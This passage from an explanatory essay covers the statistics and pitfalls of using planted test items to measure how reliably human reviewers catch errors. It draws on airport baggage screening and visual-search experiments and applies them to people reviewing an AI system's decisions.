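A reviewer who catches every test item may still have been lucky. If their true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all of n independent items is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

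upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 items, the bound is about 14 per cent, because a reviewer who misses 14 per cent of errors would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score. The figures in the last column of the table are for a reviewer who handles 50 cases a day, of which one in 100 is a test.

| Test items, none missed | Upper bound on miss rate | Working days needed |
|---|---|---|
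| 10 | 26% | 20 |
| 20 | 14% | 40 |
| 59 | 5% | 118 |
| 299 | 1% | 598 |

If a reviewer misses one of 20 test items, the upper bound on their miss rate rises to about 22 per cent. An employer who wants good evidence about one person therefore has to wait months or use more test items.

Testing many people gives a group average much sooner. With 1,053 testers, Anthropic could estimate the share who refused the dangerous command to within about 2 percentage points. But one item per person gives almost no information about individuals. The result would be the same whether about one tester in seven always caught such commands and the others never did, or every tester had a one-in-seven chance of catching them.

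### When test items look different from real errors

All these calculations assume that the test items are as hard to catch as real errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues checked this assumption by having 51 screeners rate 600 test images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34 per cent of the images unrealistic. Some showed a threat that seemed to pass through another object or float in the bag. Others showed a threat where no attacker would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

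The problem mostly affected images of loose items in trays, 65 per cent of which were unrealistic, compared with 8 per cent of images of threats inside bags. Among the bag images, threats that screeners missed more often tended to look more realistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how well screeners would detect real threats. They still consider it useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on test images tend to do well in certification tests.

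*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95 per cent for baggage screeners, compared with 12 per cent for the test images at this airport. The figures come from different places and methods, so unrealistic test images may not explain the whole gap.

Planted errors in AI output could have the same weakness. The person who writes them might choose a wrong date or a missing signature, because these are easy to create and score, while the system's real errors might be plausible arguments that rest on a misread document. A reviewer could then catch every planted error and still miss the real ones. One remedy is to plant errors that the system has made before, but this leaves out the kinds that nobody has noticed.

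### When testing changes the reviewer

Test items also change the behaviour they measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among L shapes, with a T in only 10 per cent of the displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 test displays that all contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the other displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

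This is useful if the aim is to improve detection. It also means that the measured hit rate applies only while the tests continue, so performance may get worse if an employer stops testing because the results are good.

In a second experiment, people looked for two targets, T and O. When all the test displays contained the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other one. A third experiment used eye tracking to find out why. In the blocks with test displays, people found 76 per cent of the real targets, up from 68 per cent. On displays without a target, they still spent just under seven seconds and looked at about as many items as before. But they now looked first at shapes that resembled the target they had seen most often in the tests.

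This improvement would not have shown up in the time spent or the number of items inspected. If people reviewing an AI system's decisions respond in the same way, tests with wrong dates will make them better at finding wrong dates, but their hit rate on those tests will suggest a more general improvement. Becker and colleagues conclude that test targets have to resemble the real ones closely.

Adding test cases may also be less useful than adding a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that breast screening with added test cases did not detect more cancers than screening in which two people checked each image.

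### What an average leaves out

A hit rate describes a reviewer's performance over weeks or months, but an organisation may need to know whether the reviewer was paying attention when they approved a particular decision. Suppose two reviewers have the same hit rate, each missing 10 per cent of errors. One misses them at random, while the other catches every error for nine-tenths of the day and approves without reading for the rest, so every error in that period gets through.

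Becker and colleagues suggest spreading test items through the work to identify when someone's performance drops and they need a break. This requires frequent tests. If one case in 100 is a test, a lapse that lasts for 20 cases has only an 18 per cent chance of including one. With one test in every ten cases, the chance rises to 88 per cent, but the reviewer then spends a tenth of their time on fake cases, and errors are no longer rare among the cases they review.
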